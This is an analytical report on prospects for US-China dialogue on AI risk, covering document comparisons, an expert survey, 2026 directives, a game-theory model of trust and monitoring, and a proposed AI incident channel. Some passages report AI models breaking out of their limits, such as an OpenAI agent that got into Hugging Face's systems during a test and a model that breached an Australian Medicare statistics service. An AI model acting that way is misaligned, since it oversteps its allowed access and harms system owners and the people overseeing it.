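*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compares 44 documents gathered in April 2024, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, to find topics that the two countries could usefully discuss. The government texts came from a database of digital regulation and a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The rest were mostly company papers, such as the technical reports that developers publish with new models. The paper leaves out international declarations in order to focus on how each country set out its priorities at home. This was sensible because governments often sign declarations abroad that change little in domestic policy.

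Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and sorted 430 passages by the AI risk or governance approach they addressed. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic and settled their differences by discussion. They graded overlap as "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

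| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, scholars and others together |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models, including by simulated attack; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
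| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on chips and data; liability; pilot projects |

The two governments' positions overlap most on fairly uncontroversial topics. Neither would give up much by agreeing that chatbots should work reliably. The weak grade for disclosure matters more for diplomacy, because disclosure covers rules that require developers to give outsiders information about their systems, and an exchange of information between the two governments would need something similar. The strong grade for transparency mainly covers what companies tell their own users.

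"Dangerous capabilities" include helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on chemical and biological weapons, but the evidence from the Chinese side was weak. The 2024 version of a Chinese standard mentioned such weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed these tests under "content security", the same heading as gambling and pornography. The American approach was to assess how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find online. A model could pass the Chinese kind of test by refusing to discuss a banned chemical, yet still give a patient user a lot of help with the laboratory work.

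The American side of the comparison is out of date. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Trump revoked the most important of these documents, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025. Companies wrote 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the American ones, so the study often compares the American government with Chinese companies. The team did not formally measure how consistently its members sorted the passages. It also warned that the topics with the most common ground are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

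### Thirteen experts on what is feasible

Documents are a poor guide to what officials could achieve in talks. Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked thirteen people what they thought was achievable. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue could make real progress) and for value in reducing serious risks. Kimmel took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the survey is not a fully independent check on their results.

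Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials put only two topics above 50% feasibility:

- **Nuclear risk**, where the two governments already have the 2024 Lima statement to build on.
- **Repairing open-source software**, by using new AI models to find weaknesses in code that anyone can use. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help here, but the work itself would need close cooperation.

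The second idea looks attractive because Chinese and American companies use much of the same open-source code. It would also raise the question of Chinese access to the best American tools, as Project Glasswing did.

The Track II and AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four areas ranked highest: AI that helps people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks the first three ranked high because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly align.

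A survey of thirteen people can't establish much about rankings. If one of the seven former officials had changed one rating by a point, the group's average for that topic would have shifted by about 0.14, which could be enough to move it across the 50% line. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so they may share an outlook. The former officials were all American, and their Chinese counterparts might have picked different topics. The survey is more useful as advice from people who have done the job. The former officials had seen official talks stall or collapse, which may be why they expected less than people accustomed to unofficial meetings, where nobody has to commit a government to anything.

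### What the governments said in 2026

More recent official texts allow a direct comparison. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary testing framework. Three days later he signed a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which the White House published as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The clearest Chinese statement is *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), the text of an address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The conference also produced the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), which follows Xi's wording closely on several points but is weaker evidence of Chinese policy because it is in the name of an international meeting.

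| Risk | American directives, June 2026 | Chinese texts, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Prosecutors should give priority to cases where someone used AI to break into computers | Countries should jointly fight misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime |
| Cyberattacks | Secret tests of models' hacking ability, and a clearinghouse to coordinate software repairs | Leading companies should build in guardrails, given the threat to finance, electricity, telecoms and transport |
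| Biological weapons | No reference | No reference |
| Loss of control | No direct reference, but military and intelligence systems must be "controllable" | Governments should act to "forestall loss of control", and AI agents need clear limits |
| Weapons | Commanders stay accountable for how their forces use AI | AI must stay under human control, with no separate rule for weapons |

The two governments' positions overlap most on misuse by non-state actors. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Xiao proposes that the governments agree on types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Lists that also applied to states would go further than the official texts, in which neither government offers to restrain its own hackers.

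The silence on biological weapons is odd, since Kimmel's experts considered them one of the best topics for talks. Both governments have raised the danger elsewhere. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing frontier models for biological and chemical risks, and China's AI safety framework of September 2025 warned that AI could spread knowledge useful for making such weapons. Chinese scholars also worry that small groups could gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). So the two governments probably agree on this risk, but mostly in technical and planning documents. Officials could put it on the agenda without asking either leader to change position.

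The Chinese leadership has moved further in public on loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi's speech contained his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She doubted that Chinese leaders meant what AI safety researchers usually mean, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal the day before had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggested that Chinese leaders had taken the danger less seriously while Chinese models lagged behind. Lu noted that China still requires little of the companies that build the underlying models and focuses on how people use them.

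In 2024 Siddiqui and colleagues found that loss of control received much more attention in American documents than in Chinese ones. American researchers and companies still discuss it constantly, but the memorandum addresses it only indirectly, through a request that agencies fund research on making AI reliable and controllable for their missions. The two countries' leaders are therefore further apart on this risk than their scientists seem to be.

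The two governments agree on a general principle about weapons but would probably disagree about details. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days to make such systems respect the chain of command. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a policy that makes commanders, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI. A commander can be accountable for an attack without having approved each target. China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its 2018 paper for the UN defined them narrowly, as weapons that nobody could stop after launch. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban would require them to give up little.

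Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, proposes extending the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, which Track II talks would initially define. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. This view is close to the American position, since both governments want to use AI in their armed forces and say humans should stay in charge. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November would fit this shared position.

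### Safety, control and malicious use

Both governments readily sign general statements. In February 2026 they joined 84 other countries in calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, in a declaration that critics found too generic to protect anyone (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026). A bilateral agreement would need terms that officials in both capitals would apply to the same cases, and they don't yet do so for three common terms.

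The word "safety" can hide differences between the two governments' positions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official can use it for a faulty medical chatbot, a leak of state data or a threat to political stability. China's tests of AI models have focused heavily on politically sensitive content. The Trump administration has mostly avoided the word "safety" and renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. If the two governments agreed to exchange results from their "safety tests", the United States might provide data on hacking and China data on banned political topics.

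The meaning of "secure and controllable", a phrase Xi used in Shanghai, is less clear. Arcesati says that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Kimmel similarly warns that the phrase may refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. If a Chinese bank replaced an American model with a Chinese one, its system would be more "controllable" in that it depended less on foreigners, but it would not necessarily be less likely to malfunction.

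The American memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Chinese engineers could probably accept this technical definition. But the memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to switch off, weaken or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. The US government wants control over its suppliers too, and has its own reasons to prefer technology that a rival cannot interfere with. A joint promise to keep AI "controllable" would be much clearer if it used the technical definition and left out supply chains.

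The meaning of "malicious use" depends on whom a government considers malicious. In 2020 the United States took the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, off one of its terrorist lists because it had seen no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. China still treats it as a terrorist threat. If Uyghur activists abroad used a chatbot to write campaign material, Chinese officials might call that extremist misuse, while American officials would call it free speech. The two governments could also disagree about whether a hacker is a criminal or works for a state, since some hackers whom Americans accuse of working for China are contractors.

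Negotiators could avoid part of this problem if they defined misuse by the harm it causes. Neither government wants anyone, whatever their politics, to make a pathogen with a model's help. Cyberattacks would be harder to agree on, because both governments carry out cyber operations and would want an exception for their own.

### Disagreements that trust would not remove

The two governments have long differed over the UN. In 2025, Sandia National Laboratories listed the UN's role among the obstacles to cooperation, along with the values that AI rules should reflect. In Shanghai, Xi called for "true multilateralism", and the chair's statement gave the UN a central role. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States took part only at working level in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. The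 American speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU asked for an independent scientific basis for policy and warned of a race to the bottom.

Each government is also building its own group of partners. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has 29 founding members and operates outside the UN system. China therefore supports the UN but also sets up bodies outside it. The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories, including the EU, after its June summit. Kazakhstan joined both, which suggests that smaller countries don't feel they have to choose yet. Washington and Beijing could reach a bilateral agreement on AI incidents without settling their differences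 over these groups.

The two governments also want different things from AI. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good", and Xi wants countries to stop "overstretching the national security concept". The American memorandum calls for a "decisive and enduring" advantage in AI over all adversaries. Each position suits the country that holds it. A UN scientific panel put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. Even if Washington trusted Beijing to keep every promise, it would probably still want to protect that lead, and Beijing would still want to reduce it.

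The two governments may have the least room for compromise on speech. China's 2023 measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The American memorandum forbids national security agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech or embed ideological bias. Trump has also ordered federal agencies to buy only models that the government considers ideologically neutral, but a company selling to the American public is free to offer a chatbot that criticises the president, while a Chinese company could not offer one that criticises Xi. Kimmel expects the two governments never to agree on censorship and would keep it out of the talks.

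Open-weight models are harder to restrict. Xi urged countries to encourage open source, and the chair's statement supported it "in a responsible manner". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks popular open models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Schaefer also expects stricter testing before release, because more capable models are more dangerous to publish and more expensive to give away.

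The US government does not oppose open models as such. The memorandum tells national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI. American officials worry more about Chinese open models, and according to Xiao, they have considered extra security reviews for Chinese models and open-weight systems.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, and users, including terrorists, can remove the safeguards. Published models also help defenders. Xiao reports that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain an OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Even officials who fully trusted each other could disagree about whether this protection is worth the danger. They could put off discussing the UN and censorship, but serious talks about keeping dangerous tools from terrorists would soon have to address which models,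 if any, are too dangerous to publish.

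## How can distrust block an agreement both sides would prefer?

Two governments can both want to hold back on a dangerous technology and still race to build it, because each would do worst if it held back alone. A government in that position will hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. Inspections can make up for a lack of trust, but they may also reveal secrets that the rival could use, which is another obstacle to an agreement. None of this applies if a government would prefer to race no matter what its rival does. The public record does not yet show which description fits the United States and China, and the answer may differ from one AI risk to another.

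### A simple game

Suppose each country can either race to build a dangerous AI capability or hold back. The table gives the scores for a state that wants mutual restraint.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. They represent the preferences of a state that likes mutual restraint best but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. If its rival has the same preferences, game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes. Both states hold back or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

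Let p be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back gives the state an average score of 3p, and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing only if 3p is at least 1 + p, which means p is at least 1/2.

A government that sees a 40% chance of its rival holding back expects 1.2 from holding back itself and 1.4 from racing, so it races. If its rival makes the same estimate, it races too, and each scores 1 instead of the 3 they would each have scored by holding back. Neither government lied or wanted this result, but each can then cite the other's programme as proof that its suspicion was justified.

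The threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If holding back alone scored −3 instead of 0, p would have to be at least 0.8. An official who thinks the first country to build a very powerful AI system will dominate the others would use a score like −3, and so would need to be very sure that the rival would also hold back.

If monitoring catches a racing rival with probability d, early enough for the state to start racing too, the state scores 1 instead of 0 when it catches the rival, and the threshold for p falls to (1 − d)/(2 − d). If monitoring works 80% of the time, the threshold is about 0.17, so even a government that thought its rival would probably cheat could accept the agreement. Proof of a secret training run is of little use in this game if it arrives after the rival has put the finished system to use.

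If the state must let foreigners look at its own laboratories, monitoring may also expose its secrets. This exposure lowers the state's payoff by c points whenever it holds back under the agreement, which raises the threshold to (1 − d + c)/(2 − d).

| Agreement | p must be at least | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Monitoring | (1 − d)/(2 − d) | 0.17 if d = 0.8 |
| Monitoring that exposes secrets | (1 − d + c)/(2 − d) | 0.50 if d = 0.8 and c = 0.4 |

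In the last row, the harm from exposed secrets cancels out the whole benefit of monitoring. With these scores, monitoring makes an agreement easier only if c is less than half of d. If c is more than 1, no amount of trust is enough, because the state would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

In the game, both states choose once, at the same time, monitoring never raises a false alarm, and p is fixed. In practice, a rival that expects to get caught has less to gain from racing, so good monitoring should raise p as well as lower the threshold. Governments also meet again and can punish each other later, which usually makes cooperation easier, though false alarms would make it harder.

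### Why a promise changes so little

A rival's promise to hold back gives the other government little reason to raise its estimate of p. A rival that planned to race would make the same promise, because it scores 2 if the other state holds back and only 1 if both race.

A promise may not last even if it is sincere. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a settlement they prefer, but at least one will have a reason to break it later and cannot bind itself now to keep it. For example, a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

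AI could create this problem quickly. Suppose both countries hold back in good faith, and two years later a Chinese laboratory finds a cheap way to automate most of its research. Racing alone might then be worth 4 to Beijing instead of 2, which is more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. American negotiators would have overestimated p even if they had read Chinese intentions correctly when the agreement was made. Chinese negotiators face the same difficulty because the next president can drop an American promise.

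Political change at home can also make an agreement possible. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman finds that when a rival's domestic politics become uncertain, states that used to expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk and ask for intensive verification in return. In the game, a government that had put p near zero becomes less sure of that estimate, and good monitoring makes the remaining risk acceptable.

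States can also try to earn each other's trust through costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to copy. Kydd (2000) modelled this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. The main result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones are.

To be reassuring, a gesture has to hurt a cheat more than an honest state, so a large sacrifice is not enough by itself. A state that wants mutual restraint gains 2 points if a gesture turns a race into restraint on both sides. A state that scores 4 for racing alone gains 3 points if the same gesture tricks its rival into holding back, so it would accept an even larger sacrifice. Kydd's historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the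 armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found that signals shifted players' behaviour in the predicted direction. This supports the model's logic, but the players, unlike national leaders, did not have to answer to an army or a legislature.

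### The transparency–security trade-off

States rarely use monitoring to stop arms races, which is odd if monitoring can replace trust. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reject the usual explanation that states fear secret cheating. A state could prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect it. With enough monitoring, they argue, an agreement should be possible without trust, however tempting it is to cheat.

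Coe and Vaynman's explanation is the cost labeled c in the game. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage. They call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement. If no level of openness satisfies both, no agreement is possible. This is a second commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot bind itself not to use what its inspectors happen to learn.

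Iraq in the 1990s is one example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who learned enough to rule out a weapons programme would also have learned how he protected himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

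The great powers faced the same trade-off between the world wars. They limited battleships by treaty in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They never agreed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

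Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by designing less intrusive inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not safely accept such inspections itself. In later talks it asked for access to a single Soviet missile plant and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987. Inspectors could still have missed some violations, but the new design greatly reduced the security risk of being inspected (c) while keeping the chance of detecting violations (d) high enough.

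Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for a state that controls its press and whose military owns the relevant sites than for one where civilian firms own them. This suggests that the same inspection would harm China more than the United States, since outsiders already know more about American institutions. But private companies run the leading AI laboratories in both countries, and American companies probably have more technical secrets that the other side would like to learn. If c were 0.1 for one government and 0.4 for the other, with d at 0.8 for both, the first would need p to be only 0.25 while the second would need 0.5, and an agreement has to satisfy both.

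The theory is also easier to apply to weapons than to AI. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a pure cost, so a deal to avoid it leaves both sides with savings to share. A government that holds back on AI may also give up economic growth and better medicine, and so have less to gain from an agreement.

### Civilian and military AI look alike

Almost any technology has both civilian and military uses, but this complicates agreements on some technologies more than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies in 29 periods or episodes. They asked how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy used the technology. The first affects how much monitoring an agreement needs, and the second affects how many other secrets an inspector might learn.

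Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States still accepted intrusive inspections because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about anything else. Warships are easy to recognise, but navies use them for almost everything, so inspections would have revealed much more. The treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore relied on spies.

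Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination a "dead zone". Cyber weapons and drones fall into it, as did space technology from about 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a possible weapon, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that checking compliance with a full ban was impossible, and that inspections would risk exposing sensitive information.

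They also place AI in the dead zone, and expect attempts to limit military AI by agreement to face "insurmountable challenges". An inspector might need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it is military or civilian, and much the same technology may run many other systems whose secrets matter. In the game, d is therefore low unless inspectors see a great deal, and c is high if they do.

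This forecast is plausible but less well tested than it looks. Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among the cases they studied, because they leave out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. The dead zone also contains only five cases, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, though one with no way to check compliance.

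Their alternative is to limit what states do instead of what they have. For instance, a government might promise not to use AI agents against hospitals, and the other side could watch for attacks without entering a laboratory. That would keep c low. But the victim finds out only after the attack, and that delay is what makes monitoring weak in the game.

### What happened in Geneva

Neither government had proposed anything for the other to accept at the official talks of May 2024. This is partly why the talks are a less clear example of grievances crowding out AI safety than they first appear, though they are the example people cite most often.

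The talks had modest aims. In *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, Han (2024) reported that an American official said beforehand that the two sides would discuss the technical risks of AI and how each country defines "risk" and "safety". The official expected no joint statement. American officials also said their controls on technology were not negotiable. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that the American delegation planned to raise the Chinese military's growing interest in AI, though the official would not say whether a promise on nuclear weapons was likely.

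Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Chhabra was the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department accompanied them.

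Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The ministry's readout, which Geopolitechs translated, also lists the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Two years later, MacCarthy and Schonander described the meeting as a "mismatch". They said it focused on military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The official readouts support only part of this account.

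Neither readout mentions military AI as a topic. Both describe an exchange about the risks of AI and how each country manages them, as does CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which appeared on the Chinese government's website. The American complaint about China's "misuse of AI" may have covered military use, but that would not show that military AI was on the agenda.

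The contrast between the delegations also seems overstated. China sent several bodies that deal with technology, including the one that regulates chatbots, while Chhabra and Center both held policy posts. The readouts name agencies and only a few individuals, so the American side may still have had more technical knowledge. The delegations differed most clearly in their leaders, since Yang managed relations with the United States as a whole, while Chhabra and Center specialised in technology. An official with Yang's responsibilities would naturally bring up export controls.

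PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* led with the two governments' complaints about each other, but each complaint is a single sentence in the readouts. The claim that grievances took over the talks rests on later commentary, since neither government has published a record of who said what.

Harjani (2024), a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, warned a week after the Geneva meeting that export controls could derail the talks, because the two governments could not separate AI from the rest of their relationship. The Americans had come to discuss safety but had refused to discuss export controls, the Chinese side's main complaint. A Chinese official who thought that safety rules were a cover for containment would have heard little at the meeting to change that view.

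The planned second round never took place under Biden. Sun (2026) says in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that Geneva made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments. That seems to overstate the result, since more than two years passed before the next formal session. Distrust may have contributed to the delay, but so may the American election and the change of government that followed. Some contact continued, and Sun notes that after Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI.

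Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi still agreed on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons, without settling either complaint. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that neither government's policy depended on the other's, so only the timing and setting of the announcement were left to negotiate. Each government probably preferred to keep humans in control even if the other did not, so, unlike in the assurance game, neither had to trust the other.

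Unofficial talks have also survived without much trust. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has kept its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University going. But scholars who exchange ideas risk far less than a government that gives up a weapon.

### Perhaps they would rather race

The argument so far assumes that both governments would choose mutual restraint if they could rely on it. Sceptics of arms control doubt this. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, considers it naive to expect hostile states to limit capabilities they see as critical to their goals. It draws on the strategist Colin Gray, whose book *House of Cards* argued that arms control must fail.

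A change to the scores shows what this would mean.

| What the government prefers | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Would more trust help? | Would safe monitoring help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual restraint | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Racing while its rival holds back | 3 | 4 | 1 | No | Yes, if it would be caught |
| Racing in any case | 1 | 4 | 3 | No | No |

In each row the government scores 0 if it alone holds back. The government in the second row does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival, so an increase in p doesn't change its choice. It would still gain from an enforceable agreement. It would keep the agreement if it were sure its rival would hold back, getting caught meant that both raced, and the chance of detection were at least one in three. The government in the last row expects to win the race, or at least to do better in it than under any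 shared limit, so it would turn down even perfect, harmless inspections.

Evidence on both sides supports this less hopeful view. Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security calls for a lasting American advantage. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, cites a report that by early June the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. The commentary argues that China will not give up capabilities the United States is already putting to use.

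It also argues that China will not trade away its technological independence. In December 2025, Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing told customs officers to keep the chips out and told companies to pause their orders.

Distrust could explain most of this just as well. A government that expects a race will want to lead it, even if it would have preferred no race, so speeches about winning are weak evidence that it wanted one. A Chinese company that built its business on the H200 would depend on permission that Washington could withdraw, and eleven months later Washington did tighten its chip controls.

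Unlike the sceptics, Xiao blames distrust for the lack of practical cooperation on shared risks. Yet Xiao also writes that each government first asks whether a proposal would give the other side an advantage, which a government could ask even about a rival it trusted completely. Project Syndicate published a more cynical explanation of the Geneva talks, that both governments were giving "lip service" to dialogue because they wanted the rest of the world to see them talking.

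The best way to tell whether a government distrusts its rival or simply prefers to race would be to offer a check that exposes very few secrets. A government that wants mutual restraint but doubts its rival should be interested, while one that would race in any case should find another reason to refuse. The check must expose few secrets because a refusal of intrusive inspections proves little about a government's motives, as Iraq showed.

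A change in monitoring could provide similar evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972, after satellites had made missiles much easier to count. This suggests that both had wanted limits but could not check them. Vaynman and Volpe add that military missiles had also become easier to distinguish from space rockets by then. If better ways to check an AI agreement appeared and neither government became more willing to accept limits, distrust would be a poor explanation for the lack of an agreement.

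Another useful test is whether a government's position changes with its place in the race. A government that asks for limits when it is behind and rejects them once it is ahead is probably pursuing an advantage. If distrust were the main obstacle, agreements should be concentrated in friendlier periods. But states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an article in War on the Rocks, so friendly relations are not required, though they may help.

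Published accounts of the US–China talks contain no offer of a monitored limit on AI, so the most useful test of whether distrust is blocking agreement has not taken place. For now, distrust is a more convincing explanation for slow progress on some subjects than on others. Neither government would gain from a terrorist attack with a pathogen, but experts who discuss how to prevent one may reveal what their best models can do. Distrust is a less convincing explanation for the lack of limits on frontier models, because such limits would threaten the lead Washington wants to keep, even if it trusted Chinese promises.

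## Can a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

A channel for reporting AI incidents could keep some accidents from looking like attacks, but the one the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is still mostly a promise. By early December the two governments had not said publicly who would run it, which incidents it would cover or what a government should do after receiving a warning. Warnings may also come late, because AI companies have sometimes taken months to notice that their own models had broken into other people's computers. China has often ignored American calls during political crises, but it has been more willing to listen to reassurance, and it gave notice of at least one missile test. An AI alert would be more like that notice than like a call during a crisis.

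### What the channel still lacks

Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel so far in his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. He said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that each side would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The English readout of the Shenzhen summit that Xinhua published nine days later does not mention it.

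A working channel needs at least six things, and the governments have published almost nothing about any of them.

| What the channel needs | Why it matters | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| A named office on each side | A warning sent to the wrong ministry may sit unread | Nothing |
| A threshold for reporting | Officials have to know when to send a warning | It covers "serious" incidents, which nobody has defined |
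| A message format | A duty officer should not have to guess what a technical term means | Nothing |
| A way to authenticate messages | A forged warning could cause the panic that the channel is meant to prevent | Nothing |
| A deadline | A late warning looks like an excuse | Bessent wants prompt warnings but gave no number of hours |
| An agreed next step | The sender needs to know that a warning won't bring retaliation | Nothing |

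Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the US and Chinese governments still have no shared criteria for when an AI incident deserves a warning, and no common understanding of how to respond to one. A government could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two governments may have settled some of this in private. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises LaRoche's argument.

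Two governments could easily disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report. In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian service that held Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, so an American official might consider the incident too small to report. If the service had belonged to the Chinese state, officials in Beijing might have considered any American break-in serious.

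The most detailed public design for a channel is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. In one option they describe, the State Department would run the American end with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government. China's foreign ministry would run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Use of the channel would be voluntary.

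These choices are sensible in principle, since the State Department already runs a similar line to Moscow. But Bessent's Treasury leads the American side of the dialogue, and the testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the November chip rule that Beijing resents. Elmgren and Koh also hope that the Chinese regulator could pass a warning to technical experts without first referring it to political leaders, though past crises give little reason to expect that.

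Elmgren and Koh set a high threshold. They define an incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and makes "an urgent large-scale response" necessary. The test breaches that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 would probably not have qualified, because the company found no lasting harm. The three tiers of use they propose might allow smaller events to be reported as routine information. They would leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels, but in the first hours it may not be clear whether an act was hostile.

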